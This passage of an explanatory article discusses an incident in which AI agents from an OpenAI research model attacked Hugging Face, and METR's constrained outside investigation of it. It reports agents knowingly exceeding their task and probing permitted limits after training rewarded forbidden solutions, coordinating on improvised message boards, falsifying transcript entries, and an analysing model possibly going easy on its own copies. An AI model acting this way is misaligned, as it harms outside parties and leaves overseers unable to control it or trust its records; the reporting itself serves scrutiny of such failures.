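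Other people thought "rogue" was a misleading description. In *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a timeline whose title called the incident an "accidental attack". He suspected that the key was the new model's training. On this view, the agents were trying too hard to do what training had rewarded and had no rebellious purpose.

OpenAI's investigation supports much of this. Some agents received rewards during training after solving tasks by forbidden means, and attempts to probe beyond the permitted limits became more common over one of the research model's training runs. So OpenAI had accidentally taught the model some of the habits that led to the attack.

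A bad habit from training might be easier to correct than a settled hostile goal, but not necessarily easier to stop in time. The agents were numerous and persistent, and they knew they were exceeding their task. A developer would need the same alarms and authority to halt them whether a habit or a goal was the cause.

OpenAI described the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. The attack on Hugging Face may have been an outlier, but some of the behaviour behind it was less rare. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done so too.

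### What the investigators could not check

METR's investigators had much better access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI set the period they could examine. That period ended on 13 July, so they did not investigate the events of 19 July. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The most important question about a halt is how the company noticed and responded, and OpenAI's own account is the only source on that. The account is often unflattering, which makes it more believable, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

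OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted the removal. METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting them in again. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

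The records were also incomplete. METR estimated that it had records of just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise it. They found that Sol made mistakes and often judged the agents too charitably. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.
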